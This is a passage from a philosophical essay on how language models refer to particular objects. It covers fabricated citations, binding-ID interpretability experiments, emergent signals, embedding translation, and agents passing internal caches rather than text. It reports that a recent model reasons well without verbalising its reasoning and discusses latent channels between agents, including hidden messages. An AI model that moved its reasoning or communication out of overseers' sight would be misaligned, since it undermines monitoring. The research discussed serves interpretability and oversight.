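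Tay also warns that a database with loose matching rules may attach a fabricated reference to a real article with a similar title. The Dilapedes case shows why this is a mistake. Even if Williamson later published an article under the invented title, the existing citations wouldn't be citations of it.

### What remains without an object

Suppose two AI research assistants have a reference to Williamson's supposed 2021 article in their notes, and one got it from the other. Both use the article to support claims about data in schools, and both would look for it in the same volume of the same journal, so their representations have the same role. This role also distinguishes their thoughts about the article from any thoughts about Vulcan. The Russellian view has trouble explaining that difference, because neither the article nor Vulcan exists.

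The assistants are also coordinated, which makes them easier to correct. If Williamson tells one assistant that the article doesn't exist, it can pass the correction on, and the other will be able to identify the entry to delete. Two assistants that had invented the article independently might need to compare their entries first.

But if one assistant reports that the article defends collecting data on pupils and the other reports that it attacks the practice, they only seem to disagree, because there is no article for either to describe correctly. If they agreed, that would not be evidence that the article exists, because one copied the citation from the other, just as ChatGPT's web page had repeated it.

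Tay describes a way for designers to prevent such inventions. A search tool gives each passage it retrieves from a database of real publications a unique identifier. The model cites passages only by these identifiers, and an ordinary program checks that each one matches a passage the tool retrieved. The program then replaces the identifier with the full reference from the database, so the model never has to write an author, title or journal. The model may still misreport what an article argues, but a reader can open the article and check.

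## Objects in a prompt: how a language model keeps track of particular things

The bookshop's second agent could keep track of a fault because the first agent had given it a name. Most things that people mention to a language model have no name. Suppose a removal firm's assistant has this log in its prompt, in which each line records a different box:

- Ruth packed a kettle in a red box.
- Dev packed a clock in a grey box.
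- Ola packed a lamp in a blue box.
- Dev packed a clock in a grey box.

The two grey boxes have the same colour, contents and packer, and differ only in their places in the log. A person who reads the log can still keep them apart. If the reader learns that Ola dropped one grey box and Ruth put the other in the van, the reader concludes that the clock in the van is probably unbroken. Many philosophers would explain this by saying the reader has a mental file for each box. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models by examining the internal states of models answering questions about short texts.

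### How information moves through a model

A model computes an internal state for each token and revises it in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention can copy information from the states of earlier tokens into the state of a later one. For example, self-attention helps the model determine which earlier word "it" refers back to (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Roughly, the layer compares a search vector computed from the later token's state with a vector computed from each earlier token's state, and copies most from the tokens that match best.

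Attention in these models works only backwards, so the state for "grey box" can contain information about Dev and the clock, which come earlier in the line, but the state for "Dev" can't contain information about the box.

The model's only information about these boxes comes from its prompt, so its internal states must somehow record that the kettle goes with the red box and the lamp with the blue one. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) call this the binding problem in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*

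Researchers study how models solve this problem by running a model on two texts, copying selected internal states from one run into the other, and seeing how the answer changes. This gives better evidence than finding a correlation between a state and a fact in the text, because the model might never use a state that correlates with the fact.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt used short texts which stated, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches one label to both "Alice" and "France", and another to both "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer the question, it looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. They called these labels binding IDs, and proposed that the model simply adds them to the rest of the state:

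state of the name = f(name) + b(k)

state of the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here *k* is the number of the pair, and *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) are the vectors that label a name and a country as belonging to pair *k*. Because these labels don't depend on the particular name or country, Feng and Steinhardt could estimate the difference between the labels of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 texts. They then swapped the labels of the two countries and left the rest of the states unchanged.

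In LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, the exchange reduced accuracy from at least 99 per cent to between 0 and 3 per cent. The model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the names' labels had the same effect. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both sets of labels, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same size made almost no difference.

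In a smaller model, they also gave both pairs nearly the same label. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing between two countries. Although "Alice" and "Bob" were still different names, the model could no longer work out which country went with which name. It therefore needed distinct labels as well as different descriptions.

The labels also don't seem to be specific to one subject. Feng and Steinhardt took labels from texts about coloured shapes and used them in texts about three people and three countries. The model answered correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent using labels from texts of the same kind and 30 per cent with the labels removed. However, they found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism to bind things together.

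### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the process. Their stories have two characters, each of whom fills a container with a drink. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, they found evidence for these steps:

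1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering identifier, which marks it as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores copies of the identifiers of the character and container that go with it. These copies work as an address.
3. The question about Carla and the cup produces matching copies at the end of the prompt, which work as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the identifier for *second drink*.
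4. This identifier is a pointer in turn, and leads the model to the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. To test the last step, they made a second story that introduced Carla and her cup first and changed the drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the internal state at the end of this prompt into the model's run on the original story. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the state contained something like *first drink* rather than "tea", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

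This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the answers hardly changed when they altered the model's record of where each name stood in the text, gradually moving the two names past each other. They made this change after the model had assigned its labels, so the labels stayed the same.

The stories also test whether the model can keep track of what different people believe about one object. If the story doesn't indicate that Carla can see what Bob is doing, the right answer to "What does Carla believe the bottle contains?" is "unknown". If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the right answer is "beer". Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks the added sentence with a further identifier, and later uses that identifier to fetch information about Bob. They couldn't determine exactly what this information is from stories with only two characters. But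 the model keeps track of who is in a position to know the bottle's contents, as well as the contents themselves. An assistant would need this ability to notice that Jones is still thinking of the man on the train. The researchers found similar mechanisms in two other models, with 14 billion and 405 billion weights.

### Longer lists and longer prompts

Much of the early evidence came from texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to twenty and found that order was no longer enough. They studied nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights, using texts about people's musical instruments, objects in boxes and other such matters. Their basic experiment used two versions of a prompt, such as these:

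| Place in the prompt | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the state at the end of the altered prompt into the run on the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model answers next depends on what it was using to find the answer:

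| Answer to the original prompt | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|
| jam | A position: look in the second pair |
| ale | The word in the question: look for whatever goes with Ann |
| pie | A direct pointer to the answer: look for "pie" |
| tea | Nothing that affects the answer |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. With twenty items in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were near the right position but not at it. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more exact and compensated for the positional mechanism's imprecision.

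The model needs a reflexive pointer because attention works only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the state for "Tim" contains nothing about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose state mentions tea. The state for "tea" has to contain a pointer back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for how strongly the model favours item *i* in the list:

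score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position *i_P*, and its width σ is greatest for items in the middle. The square brackets equal 1 for the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism picks out and 0 for the others. The weights *w* determine how much each mechanism counts. The researchers fitted the formula to the results of their interventions on a small Gemma model. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.95. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than treating the items as equally likely.

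Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the items, such as "this is a known fact". The mechanisms still worked well after a tenfold increase in length. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the model had almost no usable information about the positions of items in the first half of the list, except the first. They suggest that this may help explain why models often overlook facts in the middle of long prompts.

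### Two boxes with one description

No two items in these experiments had the same description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues state that they used only distinct entities, so their results suggest, but don't directly show, how a model would treat the two grey boxes.

The lexical mechanism couldn't tell the grey boxes apart, because "Dev", "clock" and "grey" fit both. The reflexive mechanism probably couldn't either. In the experiment with Ann and the pie, the copied pointer led to "pie" even though the word was in the second pair of one prompt and the third pair of the other. So the pointer seems to depend on the word rather than its position, and both grey boxes have the same words. The model would then have to rely on the order in which the log mentions the boxes, which should be enough when there are only four. If the two grey boxes were in the middle of an inventory of two hundred, a model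 that relied on these mechanisms alone would probably confuse them.

Current models are far more capable than the ones in these studies and may do much better. They can also reason in writing before they answer. If a model writes "grey box 1" and "grey box 2", the text then contains a different name for each box, which the model can search for.

If order separates the boxes, the tie in Pollock's duplicate argument doesn't arise, because the model's two representations have different identifiers. A second copy of the model with the same log would have the same two identifiers, so we could match the boxes across the copies by their order.

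But suppose the firm gives the second copy the log with the newest entry at the top. This copy also has an earlier and a later grey box in its prompt, with the same descriptions, but its earlier box is the first copy's later one. If one copy reports that "the first grey box" is dented, the other will pick out the wrong box. The copies are like the two robots in the café, whose representations had the same role but stood for different cups. Each copy can still keep track of the boxes, but the two can't rely on the same phrase to refer to the same box.

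### A variable or a thought about a box?

An ordering identifier by itself looks more like a variable, such as the *x* in an equation, than a thought about a particular object. The model assigns identifiers afresh for each prompt, so the same one can mark a country in one prompt and a coloured shape in the next. If we reorder the sentences in a prompt, the model will usually give the same answers but use different identifiers to find them. A mental file should not depend so heavily on the order in which someone hears the facts.

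The label lasts for only one prompt, but that doesn't rule out de re representation, since Sosa's tourist had a thought about a particular pagoda and soon forgot it. The lack of information about the box in the label doesn't rule it out either, since Pollock's symbol for his daughter also had no internal structure. The better candidate for a de re representation, though, is the label as the model uses it in this prompt, together with the information it connects, rather than the label by itself. Similarly, "she" can stand for anyone, but on a particular occasion someone can use it to think and talk about one woman.

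To count as de re, the representation should at least let the model trade on identity when it combines information about the same box. The experiments give some evidence that it does, because the model gets from Carla and the cup to the coffee by matching identifiers. But the stories usually put everything about an object in one sentence. Testing the model on a log that mentions a box's colour on one page and its destination on another would give better evidence.

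The representation should also persist after a correction. Suppose a later entry reads, "The box Ola dropped was green, not grey." A model that keeps track of the box should update its colour and still connect the box with Dev's clock. Researchers could test whether the model keeps using the old label or starts again with a new one by swapping the two boxes' labels before and after the correction. None of these studies reports such a test.

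Even if a model passed both tests, its internal mechanism wouldn't determine which box it was thinking of, because the mechanism works just as well for Ann, Joe and Carla, who don't exist. The grey boxes are real. Dev packed them, and someone at the firm recorded it. If the model has thoughts about them, it is in much the same position as Pollock's listener who heard about the white car. The history of the log connects the model to the boxes, and the identifiers distinguish one box from the other.

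Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why looking inside the model can't settle this by itself. They use Jerry Fodor's example of an internal state that occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The correlation doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents *dog or horse in poor light* and is always correct. Landau and Keren think we also have to consider the state's function, including how later parts of the system use it.

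Copying internal states between runs provides some of this evidence by showing what a state causes the model to do. But an identifier that leads the model to the fourth line of the log could stand for the fourth box, the fourth line or the last few words of that line. Another experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues supports the third possibility. They copied a reflexive pointer to "cod" into a run whose prompt didn't contain the word, and the model didn't answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the state from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word. So the pointer leads first to a word in the prompt.

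I don't think this shows that the model represents only words. When Ben says "he" and means the surgeon Ana has just mentioned, his pronoun also gets its referent from a phrase in the conversation, but he is still talking about the surgeon. It does mean that these experiments are direct evidence only of coordination between representations, and indirect evidence of reference to things outside the prompt. In the models researchers have examined, the information about an object is spread over the states of several words, and matching identifiers group it together as a folder would. This fits Goodman and Gray's view that a thinker can engage in mental filing without having mental files.

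Landau and Keren mainly criticize a different argument, which is based on similarities between models. Several researchers have found that as models improve, their internal states become more alike, in the sense that inputs with similar states in one model tend to have similar states in another. Some have concluded that the models are converging on a representation of reality. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity doesn't determine what any state represents. They also cite later work which found that larger models produce more similarities by chance, and that many of the reported effects disappeared after researchers corrected for this. The removal firm's case is another reason for caution, because two copies could arrange their information about boxes in exactly the same way while working from the logs of two different houses.

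### What developers can read off

A developer at the firm may want to know which grey box the assistant has in mind before it sends someone to the van. Several tools turn internal states into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. For either of Dev's boxes, it would presumably produce words such as "grey" and "clock". *LatentQA* describes a decoder that answers open-ended questions about internal states, so a developer could ask it which box the model has in mind. It is unclear whether the decoder could tell two such similar boxes apart.

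Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an internal state *h* into a short explanation in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the explanation alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where *V* writes the explanation and *R* turns it back into a state. The reconstructions captured between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the original states. Nothing in the training directly rewards an explanation for being true, though the researchers found that explanations became more informative as training went on.

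The mistakes in these explanations matter particularly for de re thought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations usually get the theme of a text right but can be wrong about specifics. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the explanation may name a king the text doesn't mention. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers read explanations for their themes rather than for single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

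This weakness may be worse for the grey boxes, because the model's states for them would differ mainly in their ordering identifiers, which Prakash and colleagues located in a small part of the state. The explanation "a clock that Dev packed in a grey box" might be enough to reconstruct most of either state, so training would do little to make explanations specify which box it was.

Developers could test this by editing an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation suggesting that the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout. They converted both versions back into internal states and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. In the removal log example, a developer could change "the first grey box" to "the second grey box" in the explanation and see whether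 the assistant sends someone to a different box.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and concludes that it has become more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect internal states directly. Anthropic has used explanations of models' internal states to audit new models before release. But each explanation takes hundreds of tokens to generate, so the company considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

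At present, these tools are better at revealing what a model represents about an object than which object it represents. Even a perfect tool would reveal only that the assistant meant, say, the second grey box in the log. To find that box among the others in the hall, the developer would have to ask Dev or check the order he packed them in. This would be easier if Dev put a numbered sticker on each box and wrote the number in the log.

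## AI agents that communicate without human words

Dev's numbered stickers would help two AI agents as much as they help people. But AI agents can also communicate without words or numbers that people chose. Some agents invent their own signals, some networks can use a translation of another network's internal states, and some models receive another model's states directly. Direct transfer matters most for Pollock's argument, because two copies of one model can pass each other the states they compute with.

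### Signals that agents invent

Researchers study invented signals with the referential game, in which a sender has to signal to a receiver which of several things is the target. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built a version for two small neural networks:

1. Both networks get the same two photographs, say of a cat and an apple. Only the sender gets the information that the cat is the target.
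2. The sender chooses one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. None of the symbols means anything at the start.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and chooses a photograph.
4. If it chooses the cat, training makes both networks more likely to repeat what they did.

After training, the networks succeeded in 99 or 100 per cent of games. Things in the same category, such as weapons or mammals, shared a symbol more often than expected by chance. Some senders used only two symbols, roughly for living and non-living things.

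Lazaridou and colleagues then gave the networks different photographs of the same kinds of thing, to encourage them to develop symbols for kinds. If the target was a dog, the sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The networks still succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time. But they no longer shared a referent, since each picked out a different dog, like the café robots with their separate cups.

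Bouchacourt and Baroni (*How agents see things*, 2018) repeated both games and then tested the trained networks on pairs of images made of random noise. Guessing would succeed half the time. Networks trained on the same photographs succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87 per cent, so the networks didn't need to recognise objects such as cats or apples to use the symbols.

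Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared which photographs each network represented as similar. In the game with shared photographs, the sender's pattern of similarities correlated at 0.98 with the receiver's, but at only 0.33 with that of the image-recognition network that supplied their input. Two photographs of avocados that were close together in the input ended up far apart, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone ended up almost in the same place. With noise images, swapping which image was the target changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99 per cent of pairs. This suggests that the networks were comparing the two images. A symbol may have worked like "the taller one", which refers to Ruth when she is standing next to Dev but not when she is standing next to Ola.

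When the networks get the same images, they agree on which one is the target, and they probably represent it in much the same way. But an observer who translated one of their symbols as "avocado" would be wrong.

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) explains why success in the game reveals so little about meaning. It proves, under mild assumptions, that agents can solve the task perfectly using messages with no consistent meaning if the receiver only has to pick the target out of a set, but not if the receiver has to reconstruct the target from the message.

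In the early games one network always sent and the other always received. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained whole populations in which every agent does both and none has access to another's internal states. A speaker scores each word *w* for a target *t* roughly like this:

score(w) = s(t, w) − max s(j, w), over the other objects j in the scene

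Here *s* measures how well the speaker's representation of a word matches its representation of an object. The best word fits the target much better than it fits anything else in view. After each exchange, the listener learns to interpret the word and to use it as the speaker did. Toquebiau and colleagues found that large populations settled on shared conventions in this way, and that more conventional languages were easier to learn. This imitation partly fills the role of the intention Kripke required of anyone who picks up a name, which is to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. However, these agents learn words that apply to any object that fits them, not names for individuals.

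Language models that can process images are already trained on English when they start a communication game. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, found that some invent words such as "Surfdog" when limited to one word, and that similar models can partly coordinate on invented words without exchanging a vocabulary first. According to *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), GPT-5 agents pick out the right pictures without developing descriptions specific to one partner. They also shorten their descriptions much less than people, who already do so at the second mention.

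### Translating one network's vectors into another's

Two networks that have never played a game together need some other way to match their representations. Many search tools use embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. An embedding model gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, but two models may give the same text completely different vectors. A translation between the models can be learned from pairs of vectors if both have embedded the same few thousand texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a translation without such pairs.

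Their system, vec2vec, trains on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. It translates a vector in three steps, which we read from right to left:

F = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

A₁ moves the vector from one model's space into a common space, T processes it there, and B₂ moves the result into the other model's space. Training pushes the system towards four goals:

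- A separate network that tries to detect translations can't distinguish them from the other model's real vectors.
- A vector that goes into the common space and straight back to its own model comes out unchanged.
- A vector that the system translates into the other model's space and back again also comes out unchanged.
- Any two vectors are as similar after translation as they were before.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation by finding the closest of 8,192 real vectors. Between models trained only on text, the closest vector was the right one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The system had trained on questions and passages from Wikipedia, but it usually worked on tweets too. On medical records, its accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. For one pair of models, accuracy fell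 from 91 per cent to nearly zero when Jha and colleagues stopped training the system to preserve similarities. Training was unstable, so they tried several starting points and kept the best result.

### Two gloves and a scarf

A translation can meet all four goals and still be wrong. Suppose that network M represents three things as points on a plane, and that network N also has three points, which we haven't identified:

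| Network M | Network N |
|---|---|
| left glove: (−1, 0) | p: (0, −1) |
| right glove: (1, 0) | q: (0, 1) |
| scarf: (0, 2) | r: (2, 0) |

In each network, two of the points are 2 units apart and the remaining one is √5 units from both. So *r* must be the scarf. But there are two ways to match the gloves:

- (x, y) → (y, x) takes the left glove to *p* and the right glove to *q*.
- (x, y) → (y, −x) takes the left glove to *q* and the right glove to *p*.

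Both mappings preserve every distance, and we can reverse either without loss. Both also map M's three points exactly onto N's, so if texts mention the two gloves equally often, no detector could identify which mapping we had used. If the networks agree about the world, one of these mappings confuses left with right, and we can't determine which from the structure.

More information can break the tie. Suppose M also represents a wristwatch at (−2, 1), nearer the left glove because most people wear a watch on that side. Suppose N also has a fourth point at (1, −2). Only the upper mapping takes the watch to that point, so *p* is the left glove. A hat at (0, 3) wouldn't have helped, because it is equally far from both gloves. A single known pair would also break the tie, for example if somebody told us that *p* stands for the left glove.

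This is the same kind of symmetry as in Pollock's argument, except that the gloves are different objects, so choosing wrongly gives the wrong referent. Jha and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary text contains plenty of details that break such symmetries, as the wristwatch does. Structure helps less when two items are as alike as Dev's grey boxes, and not at all when the same words are about different things. If people in two towns write "The bakery is selling its van", an embedding model gives both sentences the same vector, and even a perfect translation of that vector won't determine which van is meant.

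Details about particular things also tend to get lost. When Jha and colleagues used another tool to turn translated vectors back into text, an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" came back as a text about an employee's complaint that mentioned "NROn".

### Are networks converging?

Landau and Keren criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on one representation of reality. They report that some similarities, at a more local level, remained after a correction for chance. Jha and colleagues defend a stronger version of the hypothesis for text, on which networks become so alike that we can learn to translate between them without paired examples.

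Vec2vec is very unlikely to find the right vector among 8,192 by chance. But the models it worked best on had all learned from text, by similar methods, so they may be alike because people's writing is alike. The weak results with CLIP fit this explanation, though they come from only one model. Even if every network converged on the same structure, the two bakeries' vans would still have the same vector.

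### Passing internal states directly

Attention uses a key vector to find an earlier token and a value vector to copy information from it, and a language model caches both. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of ways to pass states between models, treats this cache as the richest message one model can send another. The states of a single layer contain less information, and the vectors for the input tokens contain even less, but those are easier to use in a model with a different design.

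*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass whole caches to each other. In one arrangement, four copies of a model work in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes an answer. The other three reason without words, by feeding their final internal state back in as their next input, usually for 40 to 80 steps. Each then passes its cache to the next copy, which puts that cache in front of its own.

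Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because they prove that a copy working from the cache gives the same outputs as if it had received the previous copy's output directly. Passing caches was 2.8 per cent more accurate on average than exchanging text, and about four times as fast. But on a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen model scored 1.6 points lower with caches than with text.

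Different models can't simply exchange caches. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), by Fu, Min and colleagues, a small trained network called a fuser connects a sharer to a receiver. Both models process the same text, and the fuser uses the two caches to compute a correction to the receiver's:

new cache = C_receiver + F(C_receiver, C_sharer)

On average, receivers were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate with this method than with written messages from the sharer. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with a translation of the sharer's, instead of adding a correction, accuracy fell to 21 per cent, no better than guessing among four options. On one science test, one receiver model scored 45.8 per cent after ordinary training, 50.6 per cent with itself as sharer, and 52.6 per cent with a different model as sharer, so most of the improvement didn't depend on information from a different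 model.

Newer systems have similar limits. *StateBridge* (2026) passes internal states without training, partly because caches are incompatible when two models have different layer arrangements. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), a channel trained on one task gave no detectable benefit on new ones.

As with the noise images, better answers don't prove that the receiver used what the message was about. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) ran LatentMAS but gave the receiver a message about a different problem. On competition mathematics, messages about the right problem raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, and messages about the wrong problem still raised it by about 8. For a larger model, the gains were 10 points with the right messages and 8 with the wrong ones. These figures are rough because the tests used only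 60 and 40 problems.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, made the receiver depend on the message. The sender read four invented pairings, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver had only a question about which of the four names went with a certain word. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which passes the caches of only some layers. These are the receiver's average scores, where guessing would give 25 per cent:

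| System | Right cache | Cache with irrelevant pairings | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24% | 11% |
| KVComm | 32% | 24% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 21% | 23% |

LatentMAS transferred the pairings perfectly. Cache-to-Cache transferred nothing that the test could detect, perhaps because its fuser was trained with both models processing the same text, so it never had to carry information that only the sharer had. On school mathematics and science questions, which receivers could answer alone, passing a wrong cache through LatentMAS instead of the right one made little difference.

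With the cache from another question, LatentMAS scored below chance because the receiver used that cache. About 64 per cent of its answers were correct for the other question. It treated the pairings in the cache as the ones it had to answer about, with no premise connecting the two. This resembles what Prosser calls transparent communication, in which a hearer doesn't have to interpret the speaker. It also shows how transparent communication can go wrong, since the receiver was no better placed than Jones to detect that the subject had changed.

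### What copies of one model share

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, the internal item that carries the content, as ink on paper carries a message. Two copies of one model have a ready-made mapping between their vehicles, which matches each number in one copy's internal states with the number in the same place in the other's. LatentMAS relies on this mapping. If M and N had been copies, they would both have had the left glove at (−1, 0), and we wouldn't have needed a wristwatch.

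This mapping is the right one because somebody made one copy from the other, not because the units are in matching places. We could reorder the units in one copy, along with the weights that connect them, and it would work exactly as before, but the right mapping would have to follow the reordering. Pollock was right that we can't usually check whether two computers' memories contain the same LISP atom. But if one memory is a copy of the other, we can ask which atom came from which.

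Matching vehicles don't guarantee shared content, since two copies of the removal firm's assistant could be in identical states while working from the logs of two different houses. A state's history also matters to its content. Like Wheeler's accidental duplicate of ChatGPT, a cache produced by a computer fault would have no history connecting it with Dev's boxes, even if it were identical to the assistant's.

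Copies that branch from one prompt have much more in common. Suppose the assistant processes the log of one house, and an operator saves its cache and starts two copies from it, one to plan how to load the van and the other to handle the insurance. Their states for the first grey box have the same role and come from the same computation on the same log, so they are about the same box. Each copy can also rely on the other to mean that box by "the first grey box". Two copies that processed the log separately could share reference to the box almost as well, like Ines and Walter reading the same letter from their landlord.

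There is a good argument that the branched copies also share a content. If the operator had started only one copy, we would say that the assistant was continuing where it left off and thinking of the box as it had before. Starting a second copy on a different machine changes nothing inside the first. So each copy thinks of the box in the same way the assistant did before the branch, and therefore in the same way as the other copy.

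Pollock could object that a content belongs to one thinker, and that there are now two. But then the copy handling the loading would lose its old way of thinking of the box because of something that happened on another machine. A better reply might be that there is still only one thinker, running in two places. This is plausible while the copies' states are the same, but less so once one of them is arguing with an insurer and the other is loading a van. The argument also doesn't cover thoughts that the copies would express with "I" or "here", since these words may refer to different things for each copy.

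### Duplicates after the branch

The duplicate argument can also be answered for branched copies. Suppose there was only ever one grey box, but Dev logged it twice by mistake. The assistant has two representations of it, A and B, much as Nora had two of the first sailor. After the branch, both copies have an A and a B. If A and B have the same role, role alone can't determine whether one copy's A matches the other's A or its B. But both As come from the earlier log entry and both Bs from the later one, and this history pairs A with A and B with B.

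The tie comes back if one copy corrects the mistake. Suppose Dev tells the copy handling the loading that he entered the box twice, and it combines its two representations into one, C. The copy handling the insurance still has A and B, and it may accept that one box is insured while doubting that the other is. C can't have the content of both A and B, and because it comes from both, its history no longer gives a reason to match it with one rather than the other. This is Pollock's argument again, and the same problem Wendy and Peter had, although the copies started out with the same thoughts. So branched copies avoid the duplicate argument only until one of them merges or splits representations that the other doesn't.

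### When the copies see different things

Most of what the copies learn after the branch won't make them merge anything. Suppose the log is correct and there are two grey boxes. The copy handling the loading learns that Ola dropped the first box, and the copy handling the insurance learns that the clock inside it is an antique. If every belief about the box is part of a representation's role, and role determines content, the copies stop sharing a content as soon as one learns something about the box that the other doesn't. But people learn new things about their friends without starting to think of them in a new way each time. If a person's way of thinking of a friend can stay the same as they learn more, so can each copy's way of thinking of the box.

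The new facts also don't change which box the copies are thinking of. That could change slowly, as it did for the man who came home to his lover's twin. If somebody swapped the first grey box for another and one copy dealt with the replacement for months, that copy's thoughts might come to be about the replacement, while the other copy's thoughts were still about the original.

Objects that the copies first hear about after the branch are a more immediate problem. Suppose the log listed four boxes. Ruth tells the copy handling the loading about a fifth, a green one in the attic. A customer tells the copy handling the insurance about a green box that went missing from a different house. Each copy may give its new box the identifier for *fifth box*. The mapping that worked for everything in the log would then pair two different boxes.

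If the copy handling the loading then passes on its cache, the insurance copy may conclude that the missing box is in the attic. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this case, but their receivers usually answered from whatever cache they got. A written message might have mentioned the attic of a particular house, and the insurance copy could have noticed that this was the wrong address. With a cache, the operator would need to record which copy learned about each box and when. The copies can assume they mean the same box if they learned about it before the branch. For any later box, they have to check whether they mean the same one.

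## A person and an AI solving a puzzle together: establishing shared reference

A person and a model don't share a past the way branched copies do. If they need to pick out one object among many, and it has no name, they have to work out which one they mean by talking.

The classic study of how two people establish shared reference is Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986). One person, the director, had to get another, the matcher, to arrange twelve tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, in a certain order. As Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later described it, the partners could talk as much as they needed but couldn't see each other's arrangements, and they matched the same figures six times in different orders.

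Descriptions got shorter with each round. Someone who first describes a figure as an amber-orange dinosaur will soon just say "the dinosaur". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained this by treating reference as joint work. The speaker offers a description, and the partner either accepts it, often by carrying on, or helps repair or replace it. Psychologists call the resulting agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and specific to the two people who made it. Shortening is a useful measure for other pairs, because "the dinosaur" works only if the partner remembers which figure it was for.

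### Four pieces out of twenty-four

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts this kind of experiment for a person and a language model. Common ground is what two partners both know or assume and are aware of sharing. In the benchmark, a Helper has a picture of a pattern made of four pieces but can't see the full set of pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must reproduce the pattern without seeing it. They communicate by typing and solve four puzzles after a practice one. The same pieces keep coming up in new patterns, so the partners can reuse any names they agree on.

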